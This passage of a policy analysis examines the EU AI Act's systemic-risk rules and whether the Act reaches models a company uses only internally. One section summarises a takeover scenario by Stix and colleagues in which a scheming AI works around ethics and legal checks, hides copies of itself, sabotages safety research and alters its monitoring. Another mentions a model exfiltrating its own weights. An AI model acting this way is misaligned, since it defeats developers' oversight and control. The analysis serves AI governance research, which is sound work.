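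The Code's requirement for independent testing goes further than Pistillo and Stix's proposal, which relied on companies' internal tests. It also creates demand for the evaluations Apollo sells. Apollo could get work from governments too. The AI Office planned a €9.08 million tender for outside contractors to help it assess the risks of general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Companies have obvious reasons to go easy on their own models, which is an argument for independent testing. But Apollo's commercial interest is a reason to want support for the requirement from people who do not sell evaluations.

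### Objections to the systemic-risk rules

The best-known objection concerns the computing threshold. Google warned in 2023 that thresholds "might not be the best proxies for measuring risk" in such a young field. In a statement published with the Code, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter said they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers, but that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures based on capability and give companies a fast way to contest their classification, which would keep the tier but change how models are assigned to it. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, welcome the move to regulate before harm occurs but doubt whether the rules are enforceable and will keep up with the technology.

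Business groups have mainly objected to the cost for European firms. ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"* reports that the trade association DigitalEurope and other industry representatives warned that the law could regulate AI start-ups "out of existence". Google agreed to sign the Code, but said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it remained concerned that the Code and the Act could slow AI development and deployment in Europe.

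Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, argued the reverse in GZERO Media's *Is the EU's landmark AI bill doomed?*. A fault in a foundation model spreads to every product built on it, she said, so regulating the model spares start-ups from liability and high compliance costs. Daniel Privitera, who heads a German centre on AI risks, told Table.Media that strict rules should apply only to the strongest models. He thought letting American developers write their own rules would harm Europe. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, both later helped chair the drafting of the safety chapter, so they are not neutral judges of the result.

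How much work the Code adds also depends on what companies were already doing. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with the voluntary commitments and practices of leading AI companies. Where the two overlap, those companies should have fairly little extra work, though a newcomer might have more. The final Code lets small and medium-sized firms comply in simpler ways.

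In 2026, Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain argued for binding rules after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities in critical internet infrastructure. The UK's AI Security Institute published tests of the model within six days, but Farrell pointed out that the British approach still depends on companies' goodwill, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The EU's rules already required providers to address this kind of risk throughout a model's life.

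Critics on the other side think the Code neglects fundamental rights. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, complained that the third draft would "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act" on transparency and rights. The final Code includes fundamental rights among the kinds of risk that companies must consider, as ALLAI notes, but discrimination and surveillance are not among the four risks they must always examine.

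The Code's chairs do not appear to have replied directly to CAIDP, though their statement suggests how they might. They understood systemic risk as risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker AI can also discriminate. That explains the omission legally, but it will not satisfy people who wanted the largest models to meet a higher standard on rights. Stix does not seem to have publicly answered any of these objections, even though non-discrimination was one of the seven requirements of the expert group she coordinated.

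## Whether the Act covers AI used only inside the company that built it

The duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. But a company can use a model itself for months before releasing it, or never release it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, called this internal deployment and argued that it had almost no governance. Stix was the lead author, and seven of her eight co-authors worked at Apollo.

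### Why the strongest systems may stay inside

Stix and colleagues expected, mainly for economic reasons, that companies would use their best systems internally first and perhaps never release some of them. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive workers, and a system that does part of their work helps the company build its next system sooner. Selling access to the system would bring in revenue, but it would also let competitors use it.

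They acknowledged that the public evidence for this was limited. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 but presented it to the public only in early 2024. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, planned to have no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. The OpenAI examples show delayed releases, not decisions to keep a model in-house, and a delay can be good if the company uses it for safety work.

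Internal systems may also be more dangerous than the public versions. Researchers sometimes work with "helpful-only" models, which obey even harmful requests. An internal system might be able to start training runs, change the company's code or edit the software that monitors it. Outsiders cannot check how common this is, and Stix and colleagues call their comparison speculative.

### Two scenarios and five recommendations

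In the first scenario, people lose control of AI that a company uses to automate its AI research. Each system helps to build a better one, which then takes over the work. To illustrate the possible speed, Stix and colleagues assume that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, so that the same performance takes a third of the computation. If using AI to do the research raises that yearly factor to nine, the company makes a normal year's progress in six months, because the square root of nine is three.

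This doubles the speed of progress, rather than tripling it as they say. Tripling it would mean a factor of 27 a year, and a normal year's progress would take four months. The calculation also assumes the speed-up, so it is not evidence that AI can produce one.

The danger is greater if the system is scheming. In their example, a company tells a system to improve AI research, and the system cuts training costs by two-thirds. The impressed developers give it more resources and freedom. Ethics reviews and legal checks slow it down, so it learns to work around them, and each success reinforces this behavior. It might eventually hide copies of itself, sabotage safety research or alter the monitoring systems. By the time anyone notices, the developers may be unable to regain control.

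In the other scenario, a few people gain enormous power without anyone outside the company noticing. If progress comes from better software, the company doesn't need to build new data centres that might attract attention. A small group of executives and researchers could gain abilities in hacking, persuasion and military planning that rival a state's, and use them to overthrow an elected government. The company could also gain power without anyone plotting it, if governments came to depend on its systems for critical decisions.

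Stix and colleagues give no probability for either scenario. But a much smaller failure, such as an internal coding system that disables a safety check, would already justify some oversight. They recommend that companies:

- extend their safety policies to internal use and test systems for scheming before it begins;
- set rules on which staff may use a system and for what;
- create a technical team to monitor internal use and a separate board to approve it;
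- share test results and safety measures with selected staff and government agencies;
- prepare emergency plans together with governments.

They would give the general public only an outline of these arrangements, partly to avoid encouraging a race between companies. That would leave journalists and independent researchers with little to check. Testing for scheming before internal use would also bring Apollo more business.

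### The argument from "own use"

Stix and colleagues also reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts to see whether their wording could cover internal deployment. Their argument about the AI Act has three steps:

1. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service.
2. Under Article 3(11), putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
3. A company that makes a system available to its own staff supplies it for its own use, so the Act could apply.

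The appendix discusses two passages on research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before the company markets it or puts it into service. Stix and colleagues think this supports their reading, because the exemption ends once staff can use the system. Recital 25 is harder to square with their reading, because it excludes systems and models that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". They reply that a recital is not binding and cannot override an article.

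The report considers whether the Act's wording "could in theory" include internal deployment, but does not claim that the Act covers it. A footnote explains that the report only assesses the wording and does not recommend that reading. Citing the report as Stix's opinion on the Act's scope therefore overstates what it claims.

The argument is plausible for AI systems, but it makes two mistakes about models. Stix and colleagues quote Article 2(1) as though a provider could put a general-purpose model into service. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* uses that phrase only for systems and applies to models only when a provider places them on the market. They also overlook Article 2(6), which contains the research exemption from Recital 25 in almost the same words. Their reply about recitals therefore fails, because an article is binding.

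If the Act covered an internal research assistant only as a system and not as a model, the company would have few duties, because AI research is not on the high-risk list and the systemic-risk duties apply only to models.

### Recital 97 and the Commission's reading

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act offers a way to cover a model used only inside the company that built it. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission read these sentences together in its questions and answers of December 2024 and concluded that the exception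 does not apply to models with systemic risk.

This is good evidence that the Act covers internal use, because an exception for internal use would be pointless if such use could never count as placing a model on the market. But Article 3(63) excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Recital 97 is also no more binding than Recital 25. A court could use it to interpret "placing on the market", but not to add a rule that Article 2 lacks.

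The Commission's later statements support different answers. Its 2025 guidelines list some internal use as an example of placing a model on the market, as the law firm Freshfields notes. The Commission's *General FAQ* limits the internal use that counts to processes essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. In a separate set of answers, available in April 2026, the Commission described placing on the market as the first "commercial supply" of a model, which sounds more like a sale. But it also took the view there that the systemic-risk duties apply from the moment a model has the relevant capabilities, which could be before its release.

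The Commission had promised to clarify what providers must do during development, before a model reaches the market. The law firm Orrick found no significant explanation of this in the guidelines (*EU Commission*, 2025).

### Pistillo's fuller analysis

Pistillo (2025) examined the question in much more detail in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum published in December 2025 and revised in January 2026. Apollo Research, in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), presents the memorandum as building on the April report, but Stix is not an author. Pistillo quotes Article 2(1) correctly and treats Article 2(6) as the main exception.

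He describes four ways in which the Act might cover an internal AI system:

- The company puts it into service for its own use in the EU.
- The company places it on the market, if that phrase includes supplying a system for use in its own business.
- Staff in the EU use it, which could make them "deployers", the Act's term for those who use a system under their own authority.
- The system runs abroad, but people in the EU use its output.

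He has doubts about stretching "placing on the market" this far, since it would then mean almost the same as "putting into service".

For models, Pistillo relies mainly on Recital 97. A model needs tools, computing power and access to code to do much research, and adding these makes it part of a system. He also points out that excluding models used only inside a company would be strange, because the Act would cover weaker, specialised AI there but not the most capable models. This is a reasonable argument about the law's purpose, though the drafters may have been thinking only of products for sale.

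The exemption in Article 2(6) is harder to interpret, because the Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research. Scientific research under REACH takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes improving a production process.

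By analogy, he would exempt a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the fault, but not a system that makes the company's chips run more efficiently or improves its training methods.

Pistillo acknowledges problems with the comparison. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN is enormous but still scientific, and the EU's data protection law treats even privately funded research and technological development as scientific. A discovery about how models learn may also end up in next year's product. The chemicals law therefore helps identify easy examples, but it does not settle how to treat a company that automates its own AI research.

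He calls the Act's application to internal deployment "an open question", but later says Article 2(1) sets a "clear-cut rule" that covers it. His discussion of the objections supports the more cautious statement.

### What the AI Office would see

Even if the Act covers internal models, the AI Office may learn little about them. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared the EU's rules with laws in California and New York and a proposed US federal law. They found three kinds of gap.

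One problem is uncertainty about whether the Act covers internal systems. Their reading of the Act is very close to Pistillo's, so it adds little independent support. Another problem is that internal systems can change every day, as staff retrain them or connect them to new tools. The Code of Practice requires companies to update their reports after a material change, but each company judges what is material. Many small changes could add up to a much more capable system without a new report.

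The third gap is the AI Office's lack of information about internal models. Under the Code, companies must give the Office a detailed report when they place a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a purely internal model, the Office would mainly receive the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. This fits poorly with their reading of the Act's scope, because if an internal model counts as placed on the market under Recital 97, the company should have to give the Office the detailed report as well.

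Some experts, including the policy researcher Miles Brundage, whom Stix and colleagues cite, had already pointed to internal deployment as a possible gap in rules meant to limit systemic risk. The Code cannot close such a gap because it applies only to models that the Act already covers. It does address internal use of those models. It treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and companies must report how they use a model to develop others.

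California's law is clearer on this point. It expressly mentions internal use and requires large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the resulting risks. But it does not define when internal use becomes "extensive", and the state has no independent way to verify the summaries.

### A US company with an EU office

Suppose a US company trains a new model with more than 10^25 operations and uses it only for its own AI research. It has not released the model anywhere. Some of its researchers use the model through a coding tool from an office in the EU.

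The tool and the model together form an AI system. The company arguably puts that system into service for its own use in the Union when it gives its EU staff access. Under Recital 97, the model would then count as placed on the market. The exception for internal processes would not exempt it, because the model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

The company has two good replies. It can argue that, under Article 2, the Act applies only if the company places the model itself on the market, and that letting its own staff use the model does not do that. It can also invoke the research exemption, but it would have to show that it developed the model specifically for scientific research and uses it for nothing else. A general-purpose model that it might later sell would probably fail this test, and work on the next commercial model looks product-oriented. The case of a model trained solely to do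 AI research would be harder to decide.

On balance, the Act probably covers the model, but the company would have a serious argument in court. Small changes to the facts could alter the result:

| Change to the example | Likely result |
|---|---|
| EU staff receive research results but cannot use the model | The Act may cover the system, but probably not the model |
| EU staff have neither access nor results | The Act probably does not apply |
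| Training took less than 10^25 operations | The exception for purely internal processes may apply |
| The company already sells another version from the same large training run in the EU | The Act covers the model, because the Commission treats both versions as one |

The last row is important in practice because companies often make several versions from one large training run, and the Commission treats them all as the same model if the same company develops them. A helpful-only version of a model already on sale in Europe therefore falls under the rules, however "own use" is interpreted. The uncertainty is mostly about models from new training runs.

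The example also shows how easily a company could avoid the rules by blocking its European staff from using the model until release. That would weaken the EU's legal claim without making the model safer, since a model that escaped from an American data centre could still attack European networks.

### Escapes from testing, and the 2026 amendments

If a model copies its own parameters out of the company's control, the Commission counts this as a serious incident, which the provider must report without undue delay. This duty is clear if the model is already on the EU market. It is least certain for new models, whose abilities the company knows least about. If a new model escapes a test environment before staff have started to use it, the company could argue that Article 2(8) exempts the whole episode as testing. The article does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape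 is hard to describe as such a test.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but did not settle the matter. The amendments changed other parts of Article 2 but not its wording on general-purpose models or either research exemption. Neither Stix nor the AI Office appears to have said publicly since then whether the Act covers internal deployment.
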